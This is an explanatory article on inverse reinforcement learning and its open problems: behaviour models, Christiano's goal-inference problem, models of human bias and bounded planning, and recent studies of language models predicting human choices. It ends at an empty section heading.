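# Inferring human goals from behaviour: the unsolved problems of inverse reinforcement learning

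## What inverse reinforcement learning does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a taxi driver, a shopper, an animal or another machine. The methods take a record of its behaviour and return a numerical description of its goals, which engineers can then build into a robot or a route planner. Some AI safety researchers hope that machines could infer human goals this way, so that nobody would have to write them down, which is hard even for small tasks. But people sometimes act against their own goals through haste, habit or ignorance, and a record of their behaviour does not show which actions were mistakes.

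### Decision processes

Work on IRL starts from a model of choice over time, the Markov decision process. Suppose Ana has a drink every morning. The *states* are the situations she can be in, which here are a full coffee jar and an empty one. The *actions* are what she can do: make coffee (if the jar is full), make tea, or spend the time walking to the shop for beans. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each state next, given the current state and action. If she walks to the shop, the jar will probably be full tomorrow. If she makes tea, the jar will stay as it is.

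A *reward function* describes what Ana wants by giving a number to each state and action. In this example, coffee is worth 1, tea 0 and the walk −0.5. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state, such as "coffee when the jar is full, shop when it is empty". Anyone who watches Ana for long enough can see her policy, but not her reward function.

Actions have later consequences, so the immediate reward of an action is not yet its value. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each day that she has to wait for it. The long-run value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, provided that she chooses as well as possible from then on:

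Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, p is the transition probability, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and "max" gives the value of the best action a′ in each. Suppose that the jar is empty, the shop is certain to be open, and only today and tomorrow count. If Ana has tea today, the jar stays empty and she has tea again tomorrow, so Q(tea) = 0. Walking to the shop has a reward of −0.5 today and lets her have coffee tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, Q(shop) = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so she should walk. With γ = 0.4, Q(shop) = −0.1, so she should stay in and drink tea, even though she likes coffee just as much.

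In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and the program finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Chess is the easy case in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs that play against themselves under this reward have surpassed the best human players. Driving is harder because a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could state the reward function for driving well. In practice, they wrote, engineers adjust the reward by hand until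 the behaviour looks right.

### Running the problem backwards

IRL is reinforcement learning in reverse. It takes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a record of what someone did in which state, and outputs a reward function that would explain the record.

Imitation learning copies a person's behaviour by fitting a policy to the record, without inferring the person's goals. The copied policy can fail when the situation changes. If Ana moves to a flat with no shop nearby, a robot that has copied "walk to the shop when the jar is empty" is of no use to her. Her reward function (coffee is good, walking is mildly bad) has not changed, and from it a robot could work out that it should order beans for delivery. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about motorways, where blindly repeating an expert's path fails because the traffic is different each time. They wrote that reinforcement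 learning is founded on the assumption that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

A 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe shows the difference. Fu and colleagues trained controllers for a four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The controller from an imitation method failed completely, but with a reward function from a form of IRL, the ant could develop a new crawling gait. Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason, to predict behaviour when conditions change. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom varied it, so past behaviour doesn't show how Danes would buy cars under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate what owners would do under other taxes.

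A reward function can also let a machine do better than the person. Suppose Ana prefers coffee but, half asleep, reaches for the tea about one morning in eight. A robot that copies her policy will serve her tea just as often, while one that has her reward function will serve coffee every day. These benefits depend on finding the right reward function, and many different ones can fit the same behaviour.

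### The behaviour model

To infer rewards from actions, an observer must assume how rewards lead to actions, including the errors a person might make. This assumption is called the *behaviour model*, and every IRL method has one, even if its designers don't state it.

The simplest behaviour model is that the person always takes the action with the highest Q. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced IRL in its modern form, uses this model. The assumption is brittle because it rules out mistakes. One cup of tea on a morning when the jar is full refutes the hypothesis that Ana prefers coffee, even if she drank coffee on the other ninety-nine mornings.

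Later methods therefore tend to allow for noise. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after a formula in statistical mechanics, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. *Human irrationality* (2021), a comparison of several models of imperfect choice, describes it as the most popular random model in reward inference. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), or in full:

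P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available to the person and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β represents how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose the jar is full one morning and later mornings do not matter, so that Q(coffee) = 1 and Q(tea) = 0, and let β = 2. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(0) is 1, and Ana chooses coffee with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. At β = 0 she chooses coffee or tea with equal probability. At β = 5 she chooses coffee more than 99% of the time, and as β grows without limit the model approaches the one in which she never errs.

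Bayes' rule lets an observer use the formula in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. For example, an observer might start out thinking that "Ana prefers coffee by 1" and "Ana prefers tea by 1" are equally likely, and then see her make coffee. The probability of that choice is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. Multiplying each by its starting probability of one half and rescaling gives a probability of 0.88 for "prefers coffee". If she makes coffee again, the probability of both choices together is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 under the second, so the probability of "prefers coffee" rises to 0.98. Each coffee multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and each tea divides them by the same amount, so a tea on the third morning would bring the probability back to 0.88.

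Much of that 0.98 comes from the observer's assumptions rather than Ana's behaviour. With β set at 0, the observer would learn nothing from any number of cups, and with β at 5 would pass 0.99 after the first. An observer who kept β at 2 but added a third hypothesis, equally likely at the start, that Ana does not care what she drinks, would end at about 0.75 after two coffees, because an indifferent person would also make coffee twice in a row a quarter of the time. Realistic problems have the same structure but need far more arithmetic, because the hypotheses are whole reward functions and the program has to work out what a person with each one would do. Steinhardt and Evans, who have written on the pitfalls of IRL, note that most work therefore uses an approximation.

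Two arguments support the Boltzmann formula. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to work by Luce in 1959. It is an instance of his choice axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If Ana starts buying orange juice, she still makes coffee about seven times as often as tea. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead assumes that a person settles for "good enough", so that their expected reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice would meet that condition. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, which builds in no further assumption about the person. In Ana's case, a shortfall of 0.12 corresponds to β = 2.

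These arguments make the formula a sensible default when an observer knows nothing else about a person's errors, but they are not evidence that people choose this way. In the formula, the chance of an error depends only on the gap in value between the options, not on how hard it is to find out which is better. It therefore predicts that people choose between two pensions as reliably as between two drinks whenever the gap in Q is the same. It also doesn't account for errors that consistently lean in one direction, which psychologists have documented extensively.

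The randomness can also be interpreted in two ways. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person makes no mistakes. In their version, which Rawat and Rust compare with the machine-learning one, Ana always takes the option that is best for her, but her reward on a given morning includes something the observer cannot see, such as a sore throat that makes tea more welcome. If these unseen influences follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), her choices follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly, with a large β when the influences are small. An early Bayesian form of IRL instead treated departures from the best action as errors. Both interpretations predict that Ana will choose tea on about one morning in eight, but a helpful robot should serve coffee on those mornings only if the tea was a mistake and not what she wanted.

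### From revealed preference to human objectives for machines

The idea that choices reveal what people want, which economists call *revealed preference*, is much older than machine learning. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the idea draws support from theorems like that of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), who showed that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a single numerical scale can represent them. McFadden turned the idea into a statistical method for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it in 1987 to choices with later consequences. In control engineering, Kalman had asked a version of the inverse question in 1964, namely for which objective, if any, a given controller is optimal.

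Ng and Russell brought the question into machine learning to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They gave methods for when the observer knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case where the observer has only a limited set of observed paths. Because many reward functions fitted the observed behaviour, they proposed picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

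Abbeel and Ng then described the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. They proved that a program could perform nearly as well as the expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, without necessarily recovering that function. The program only had to match how much of each feature the expert accumulated on average. This result is useful for teaching a robot to drive, but less helpful for learning what people value, because a program can perform a task well without having found the goal behind it.

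Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, still matches features but chooses the most random of the policies that match. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form, with a Q that takes into account that the person's future choices are random too. The program starts with a guess at the weights, computes how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the feature totals with those in the record. It then raises the weight of any feature that the real person accumulated more of, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals agree. Ziebart's group applied this to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a set of trips held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360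 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Stuart Russell has proposed a much wider use for inverse reinforcement learning than route planning, which is a narrow task with plentiful data. His slides on provably beneficial AI reduce the proposal to three ideas: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. In an essay for the website Edge, he imagined a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. The robot uses what it learns to help its owner, and does not start wanting coffee for itself.

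Russell gave reasons for optimism in the essay. People have written down, filmed or directly observed an enormous amount of human action, and the record includes their attitudes to those actions. The problem also seemed to him no harder intrinsically than learning how the rest of the world works. But he did not expect it to be easy in practice. Humans, he wrote, are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and nobody yet understood how much a small error in the values a machine had learned might be magnified as the machine got better at making decisions.

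## The easy and the hard version of goal inference

In practice, anyone doing IRL has too few observations and too little computing power. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which the AI Alignment Forum republished in 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks how much of the problem would remain without these shortages. He imagines an observer with unlimited computation and a complete lookup table of what one person would do after any sequence of observations, including sequences that will never occur. Ana's table has a row for a full coffee jar on an ordinary Tuesday, a row for a full jar after a doctor has told her to give up caffeine, and a row for every question that anyone might ask her. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considered this *easy goal inference problem*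 wide open, and thought it would be very tough even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

Nobody could collect such a table. Rohin Shah, who edited the series of posts that republished the essay, explains in *What is ambitious value learning?* that collecting it would mean putting a person into arbitrarily complicated simulations, with false memories of their life so far, and watching what they do. Researchers assume the table exists to find out whether more data would be enough. Shah calls the goal of this work *ambitious value learning*, which means learning a description of what people care about that a machine could then optimise, doing better for them than they could do for themselves.

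Christiano also describes a very easy version, which engineers can already solve. In a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, people behave almost rationally, and a simple behaviour model like the Boltzmann formula is about right. The route-planning results in Pittsburgh and Google Maps fit this description. Designing a city, running a company or setting policy is different, because each decision has consequences far beyond one simple domain. The realistic problem, which one might call the *hard goal inference problem*, includes these decisions, and the observer has only limited computation and an incomplete record that omits the person's beliefs.

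### Why the observer needs a model of mistakes

A robot that followed Ana's table would reach for the tea whenever she would. A perfectly accurate model, Christiano wrote, takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Mimicry can be very useful, since a machine could copy a good surgeon in many hospitals at once, but every copy would make the surgeon's mistakes. To decide better than the person, the machine has to depart from the table in some places, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine where. This error model also determines which behaviour the machine should keep, so Christiano called it "the main affair".

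Researchers could try to write such a model down. The ones Christiano knew of were very simple, with either random noise in the observations or random choices biased towards better actions. He objected that human behaviour comes from a tangle of interacting processes that evolution produced in the brain, not from a rational agent with some noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not the goal anyone hopes to recover. He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing all their behaviour. Cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

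The alternative is to learn the model from data, usually by scoring it on predictive accuracy. Suppose Ana's table shows that, when the jar is full, she makes coffee after more than five hours of sleep and tea after less. Perhaps she always wants coffee, and tiredness makes her pick up the wrong tin. Or perhaps she wants coffee when rested and tea when tired, and never makes a mistake. Both explanations predict every row about her drinks correctly, so accuracy on those rows cannot separate them. But a robot that uses the first will hand a tired Ana coffee, while one that uses the second will hand her tea. Ana's choices no longer look random, because the observer knows exactly when she will have tea, but what she wants is still ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved an impossibility theorem along these lines.

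Steinhardt and Evans give the more serious example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but a good assistant would not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People recognise this from their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think that such insight is hard to turn into formal assumptions. They conclude that standard IRL would not find a person's true values even from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios.

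Bob's complete table might be more helpful than this suggests, because it would include rows in which he has fully accepted the truth about his lungs. If he gave up smoking in those rows, an observer could blame his smoking on a false belief. But the observer would first have to decide that the well-informed Bob is the one to trust, and could not make that decision from the table alone.

### Why not simply ask?

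Since the table contains the person's answer to every question, the observer could look up the answer to "What do you want?" In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai proposed a careful version of this. The machine would first learn how a person wants their life to go while they work out their values, perhaps with a safe place to think, good company and help with philosophical problems. It would then learn the person's values only from lives that fit this description. Dai also suggested building a machine that is very good at philosophical questions and asking it, "What is my utility function?"

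Shah replied that Dai's two-stage plan relies on a small part of the table and ignores the rest. The plan therefore already assumes a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most and said that it could work, but that it could also be false. For instance, people say that they want freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, but thought it a stretch to say that his proposal assumed otherwise. Shah granted that the assumption was incorrect, but added that the result might still be close enough to the truth for a great future.

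Shah's reply supports Christiano's claim that a machine needs a model of mistakes, but casts some doubt on his claim that such a model would be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. "Trust what people say after careful thought" is easy to write down, but it is hard to know whether it is true, and of whom. Suppose Ana asks for tea at six in the morning, and at noon says she wishes someone had given her coffee. Most people would go by the noon answer, and would probably be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about tired people that accuracy alone could not confirm. Steinhardt and Evans mention a common form of the same idea, which treats the choices people make after enough reflection as a reliable sign of their values. They add that turning it into a practical algorithm that learns safely remains a challenge.

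Another objection is that the table may leave out part of what a person wants, because two people could behave alike and want different things. For example, a person might have one desire that guides everything they do and say, and another that an internal filter stops from having any effect. Their table would be identical to that of someone who had only the first desire. An observer could not infer the second desire from the table, even with a perfect model of mistakes, but might find it by examining the person's brain.

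This is possible in principle, but such a desire would have to be extremely well hidden. The table covers what the person would do when drunk, when confiding in a friend, and when offered the thing in secret with nothing to lose by accepting. If a desire made no difference in any of these cases, the person would have a weak claim to a machine's help in fulfilling it, and Christiano asked only for a reasonable approximation. Hidden desires matter more in the hard version because real records seldom include the moments that would reveal them.

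### What a limited record adds

An observer without the complete table can go wrong even before accounting for the person's mistakes. The observer may misread what the person did. IRL needs a list of situations and actions, which videos and history books do not provide. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots in a cockpit, where the important actions might be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow counts as an action that reveals his values. An off-the-shelf action classifier will label it one way or the other without anyone having considered the question. The observer can also be wrong about which actions were possible. If Ana's kettle is broken and the observer does not know it, she will seem to strongly dislike hot drinks. Computer logs are easier to use because they record both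 the page and the click, but they contain little information about people who rarely use computers or about preferences for physical activities.

The observer may also be wrong about what the person knew. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the program may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

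Long plans create a further difficulty, because a model with the wrong goal can still predict nearly everything a person does. Suppose a person spends 99 days on dull work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys dull work is right about 99% of the days. A model that includes the real goal could be right about all of them, but only if it also has the details of the plan right. If it is wrong about two days, it scores 98%, and a program that selects models by accuracy will choose the one with the wrong goal. If a short cut to the real goal then appears, the chosen model will wrongly predict that the person ignores it, and a robot relying on that model might try to help by supplying more dull work.

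Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that examining behaviour more closely would favour the true explanation, because someone preparing for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for pleasure. They think this is reasonable but not certain. In language modelling, for example, linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Suitable data are also scarce. Most records are short snapshots of many different people, and the services that track one person for years record mainly online activity. They would log a student's visits to the course notes, but probably not the final exam or the internship that resulted from it.

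The complete table would largely solve these problems, because they come from missing data. It includes what the walker does on learning that the café is closed and what the worker does when a short cut appears. But the ambiguity about tired Ana remains even when the data are complete.

Sometimes the person knew something that the record omits. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If nobody recorded the patients' blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though every decision was correct.

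Their method estimates how much information might be missing. It first fits one reward function to all the recorded cases, then holds that function fixed and searches for the smallest adjustment to the reward in each case that would make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. In a simulated navigation task where the expert turned left or right according to a hidden signal, ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of the actions around the turning point, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6%. The adjustments were also larger when more information was hidden, averaging 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent signals that governed two turns.

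Benac and colleagues then applied the method to intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Using all the recorded measurements, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The increase does not show that the clinicians were right, because the method assumes they acted almost optimally, and adjustments fitted separately to each patient's stay could account for real errors as well as missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that either explanation can fit and that the choice depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more, so the observer again has to decide what counts as a mistake.

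### How well AI now predicts people

Christiano expected "business as usual" progress in AI would probably produce systems that predict human behaviour relatively well and match the performance of experts. He wanted to know what else AI control would require. Since 2025 researchers have been able to test on a large scale how well AI systems predict human behaviour.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They called the result Centaur and tested it on people whose data they had not used in training. They scored it by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised models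 psychologists built for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the choice a person made, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the specialised model when the experimenters changed the story around a familiar task (0.51 against 0.61) and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task (0.42 against 0.98).

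Some researchers suspected that Centaur was merely continuing patterns in each person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training similar models and removing parts of the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the full improvement over chance, the models still scored 0.84 without the instructions. Replacing what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders lowered the score to −0.12, so the models had been using the content of the tasks. Models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters matched it on new people in familiar experiments, but larger models still did better on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet stress that predicting choices is not the same as explaining the processes behind them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether Centaur's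 success shows any match with human cognition.

The gap between prediction and goals is especially clear in CORE, a still smaller model with only 452,608 parameters, which Binz and Schulz (2026) present in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. Its layers only store associations in memory, let them fade and retrieve them, and a final step turns the result into a probability for each button a participant could press. CORE predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though it had the advantage of training on other participants' sessions from all 62, whereas Centaur had trained on an earlier collection that probably lacked some of them. As a simulated participant, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. Yet nothing in its design represents what a person wants or marks any choice as a mistake. It is weaker on tasks that require planning. Most of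 the experiments also lasted less than an hour, so they contain nothing like the 99 dull days.

Some ordinary progress in language models has made them worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz, Akata and colleagues, compares models' predictions with the responses of 208,021 people. Successive generations of *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, became better at predicting these responses. The further training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant made the predictions worse, and the gap has widened in newer models. One explanation they offer is that this training rewards correct answers and so overwrites the human biases a base model has learned. A modern assistant may therefore be worse at predicting people's mistakes than the base model it was made from.

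Christiano's table describes one particular person, and the results for predicting individuals are much weaker. In the same study, telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to answer new questions as that person would. Over 19 studies, these "digital twins" had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Models given only demographic facts such as age, income and politics scored 0.746. The twins captured slightly more of the differences between people, with an average correlation of 0.20 between their answers and the person's own, against 0.145 for demographics alone.

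Long interviews may work better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which models given interview transcripts scored 0.83 on a large social survey, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The models given interviews scored only 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices instead of reporting opinions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error can come from predicting what people in general would say, and found convincing signs of individual prediction in only a few cases.

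The first part of Christiano's forecast has come true for groups of people in short experiments, but not yet for individuals. Better prediction has also not produced the missing model of mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were too rational, and if a machine's model of a person is too rational, the machine will tend to treat the person's errors as preferences.

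## The view that better models of human error will be enough

If a machine's model of a person is too rational, one remedy is to study people's errors and add them to the model. Psychologists have studied human error for decades, and some of it is regular enough to write down as a formula. People also often infer goals from failed attempts. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) that eighteen-month-old children will offer to help an adult they have just seen try something and fail. The children have never seen the adult succeed, so they must have some grasp of how attempts go wrong. On this view, the lack of a model of mistakes, which Christiano identified, is a gap in applied psychology that researchers can fill by modelling one error at a time.

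### A known bias: putting things off

People tend to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In an example from Thaler (1981), people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A constant discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of waiting, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away.

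*Hyperbolic discounting* can model a person who plans to wait for a larger reward but later takes a smaller, earlier one. It divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of choosing between $100 and $110 a day later. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100 / 31 = 3.23 and 110 / 32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

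Steinhardt and Evans show how IRL can go wrong when it leaves this bias out. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives a reward of −1, and finishing gives a reward of R, less a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth. An observer sees what she does each day and tries to estimate R.

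Suppose the observer's model allows for random noise but no other error. Apart from slips, a rational Alice would either work on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting. In a simplified calculation, if R is 2.5, Alice loses almost nothing by waiting one more day, so under the Boltzmann formula she waits about half the time. The probability that she waits six days in a row is then (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. If R is 0, working would leave her worse off by 1, so with β = 2 she waits 88% of the time, and the probability of six days in a row is 47%. An observer who began undecided between these two values would, after those six days, be 97% sure that Alice does not care about the paper.

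Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the program also estimated the amount of noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to R being smaller than the cost of the work. When Alice finished on the last day, the program attributed her whole record to a high level of noise. After nine days of data, its estimate of R was roughly back where it had started.

Suppose that Alice discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, that R is 2.5, and that the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5 / 2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1 / 2 + 2.5 / 3 = 0.33, so she decides to do it tomorrow. She repeats this calculation each day and gets the same answer. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and she works because 0.25 is more than 0. This Alice cares about the paper and produces exactly the observed record, with no noise.

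Steinhardt and Evans's other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. We would expect both an indifferent person and a procrastinator to wait eight days. A digital assistant using the noise-only model might drop the paper from her calendar on day six, while one using the broader model would have reason to keep reminding her.

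### Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues had developed the general method behind this example. Each hypothesis in their method describes a whole person, rather than only a reward function as in ordinary Bayesian IRL. It includes a value for every outcome, beliefs about the world, a discount rate k, a level of noise, and a type. The type specifies whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they know it. A *naive* discounter expects to stick to today's plan, while a *sophisticated* one foresees the change of mind. The program calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each such person and applies Bayes' rule, as the observer did in the example of Ana's coffee.

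Their test case is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One person takes the shortest route towards the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there instead. This makes little sense for a rational person, whatever their tastes, because anyone who wanted doughnuts could have gone to the nearer branch. It makes sense for a naive discounter who prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut at close range. Another person takes a long detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated discounter might.

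If the noodle shop is closed, the detour has a further explanation: the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program can keep all of these explanations open and return linked conclusions. For example, if the person believed the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles, but if they did not, the walk is no evidence about whether they do. The program's conclusions can also differ from a simple count of choices. When someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once, the program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

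Nobody knows the true preferences of a figure on a map, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated several explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people saw one walk each, without that background, and wrote their own explanations. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the third, 50 people saw the three visits, and 54% thought the person preferred the café.

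The explanations are better evidence than the closeness of 54% to 59%. The margin of error is 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split, and the share of people who give an answer is a different quantity from the probability a program assigns to it. Still, about half of the judges did not think the most frequent choice was the preferred one. Agreement with people cannot show that the people were right, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. Their model also defines a person's preferences as the values before discounting, so it assumes that the doughnut was a lapse rather than inferring this from the walk.

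### Errors from limited thinking

Some errors come from limited foresight rather than temptation. A chess player may lose a piece because they looked only three moves ahead and the trap was five moves deep. The Boltzmann formula models such errors poorly because it doesn't account for how hard a choice is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead limit the planning. Their simulated person draws a random "search budget", the number of future situations to consider before stopping. The person searches for a route to the goal until the budget runs out, follows the partial plan that looks most promising, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens. The observer's program keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends the plans as the person moves and drops guesses that fit the person's actions badly. This also saves computation, because the program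 does not need to work out the perfect solution for every possible goal in advance.

One of their tests is a maze in which each key opens one door and then breaks, and the goal is one of three coloured gems. In one run, the person uses their first key on a door near the blue gem without noticing that they needed two more keys first, so they can never reach the gem. The program still infers that they wanted the blue gem. Eight people watched recordings of ten such runs, six of them inefficient or failed attempts, and said at intervals which gem they thought the person wanted. The program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with these people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise, even though that method had access to the complete paths in advance.

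The program also had some success with real people, whose way of planning nobody had specified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five volunteers pursuing assigned goals. Three-quarters of the way through, the program's best guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, where chance is 33%, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task with five possible goals. When a simulated planner did the stacking task and estimated its distance to the goal much more crudely than the program assumed, accuracy fell to 43%. The program also chose from at most twenty possible goals, and nobody has such a short list for a person's life.

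Models like this one draw on *resource rationality*, the idea that people are less likely to think something through when doing so takes more effort. The idea appeals to people who worry about having to list many separate biases, because one principle could explain many of them. A short search, a habit or a rule of thumb may each be a sensible way to save effort. Rawat and Rust describe a related approach that treats attention as effortful. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) assumed that it takes people effort to find out about their situation, and estimated both that effort and the reward function from their choices.

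The amount of thought people give to a decision also varies from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this into IRL. Their program learns one reward function and several policies that pursue it while looking different distances ahead, then learns which policies to rely on in which situations. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway.

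| Method | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary clearly helped, but the method that ignored goals still predicted best. The better behaviour model also made little difference to the inferred goals. The new reward function correlated with the standard one at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway, not much lower than the correlation between two training runs of the same method. The standard reward function may already have been about right, but the experiment cannot show whether it was, because it had no independent record of what the participants wanted.

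### What a known bias can reveal

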